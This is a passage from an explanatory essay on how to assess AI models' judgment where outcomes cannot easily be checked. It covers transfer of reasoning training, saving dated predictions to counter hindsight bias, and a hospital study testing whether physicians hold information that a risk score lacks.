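There is some evidence for a shared ability. Cooper and colleagues found that models' scores on philosophical arguments correlated well with their general capabilities. But they also report that in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many outside benchmarks, though not on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The evidence is also partly circular, since it shows that generally capable models agree more with the experts about philosophy, but not that the experts are right.

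In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its score on one mathematics test rose from 71.6 to 79.8. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, rose much more, from 26.5 to 64.2.

That is a large gain in a field the training did not cover, but it may have little to do with judgment. The original model had not yet learned to act as an assistant, so learning to give complete, usable answers could account for much of the gain. Arena-Hard also uses a language model as its grader. In the tests on philosophical arguments, where the models were already capable assistants, extra training in reasoning made little difference.

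Good judgment on one task doesn't always carry over to another, even within the same field. OpenAI's o3 outscored physicians on HealthBench but did worse than senior physicians at weighing new evidence about a patient. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, which found that agents had much worse judgment and reliability than human experts. Based on public anecdotes, the report also found that agents were strongest on problems where progress is easy to verify.

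It is less clear why agents are so much better at some tasks than others. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several explanations using METR's records of agents at work. It found little or no support for any of them, but attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and the method.

A method of checking may not carry over between fields either, which is a problem for Carlsmith's proposal. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), models checked their own work either by reading the reasoning or by looking only at the final answer. Reading the reasoning worked better in mathematics and programming, but much worse on tasks that required following exact instructions. A model might plan in its reasoning to write exactly three bullet points, but only the answer showed whether it had.

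A model's good record is stronger evidence of its judgment on similar questions than on very different ones. If a model forecasts elections well, its forecast for an election five years away probably deserves some extra trust, but its views on the ethics of voting deserve much less.

Researchers could test the inference in a field where outcomes can be checked. Experts would grade the arguments behind several hundred forecasts without knowing the outcomes, and the researchers would then see whether the forecasts with better arguments were more accurate. If they were, that would be a reason to take experts' grades more seriously where no outcome is available. The closest existing result is discouraging, though imprecise. Experts' ratings of research proposals hardly predicted other experts' ratings of the finished projects.

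### Returning to a judgment months later

Many judgments that nobody can check today become easier to check later. Suppose a model advises a company to delay a product because a competitor is about to cut its prices. Six months later, the company will know whether the competitor cut them. The company can prepare for that check by asking the model for definite predictions, with probabilities, and saving them with the original advice.

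Saving the predictions matters because people remember their expectations badly. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff on hindsight bias. He told people how a situation had turned out and asked what probability they would have given that outcome without knowing it. Their answers were higher than those of people who hadn't been told the outcome. The company should also have someone grade the reasoning at the start, before the outcome can influence the grade.

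Even so, the later check covers only part of the advice. The competitor may cut its prices as predicted even if launching early would have been more profitable. Advice can also change the outcome. If a company raises its engineers' pay because a model predicted they would otherwise leave, nobody will learn whether the prediction was right.

One memo can't show much. If each memo contains five predictions, a company needs five memos to collect the 25 outcomes in the earlier example, and more if the predictions depend on the same events. Experts may still disagree years later about some judgments, such as whether an approach to alignment is fundamentally sound.

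### Whether experts know more than an algorithm

Another partial check uses outcomes to find out what the experts contribute. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) showed in *Auditing for Human Expertise* that even if an algorithm is more accurate than physicians, a hospital may still need the physicians' judgment, because an expert may use information badly and still have information that the algorithm lacks.

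The researchers studied 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. They counted a patient as needing admission if the patient required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42% of the patients met this definition. A standard risk score for such patients combines nine facts, including pulse and blood pressure. The table compares the physicians' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

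| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients needing admission who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The most accurate rule would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed admission, so few hospitals would want it. But admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been more accurate than the physicians' decisions and would have missed very few patients in danger.

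To test whether the physicians knew anything the score left out, the researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine facts. They then checked how swapping the decisions within each pair would change the number of mistakes. Suppose the physicians admitted Ann and sent Beth home, and only Ann needed treatment. Swapping would turn two correct decisions into two mistakes. If only Beth had needed treatment, swapping would correct two mistakes. If both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome, the number of mistakes would stay the same.

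If the physicians had no extra information, swaps would make the decisions worse about as often as better. Among 1,000 identical pairs, 42 swaps would have made the decisions worse and 2 would have made them better. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided result less than one time in a billion. The physicians must have noticed something the score doesn't include, perhaps by asking patients whether they took blood thinners.

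The result applies to any algorithm limited to those nine facts. But a language model that read the physicians' notes or talked to the patients might pick up the same information the physicians have. Researchers can test for this by pairing patients to whom the model gives the same risk, instead of patients with the same nine facts. If physicians can still tell which patient in a pair needs treatment, they have information that the model's estimate doesn't reflect.

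The test shows that the extra information exists, but not how useful it is. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs provided any evidence, and the physicians' decisions were still less accurate than the simple rules. The test also assumes that the expert's decision doesn't affect the outcome, which was roughly true here because a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment.

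College advisers, by contrast, meet students to change what happens to them. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to such cases by checking whether advisers direct their help according to something the college's records leave out. Passing is necessary but not sufficient to show expertise, since advisers might identify the right students and then give them useless advice.

Both versions of the test need a recorded outcome for each case, so neither can show whether a philosopher notices something in an argument that a model misses.
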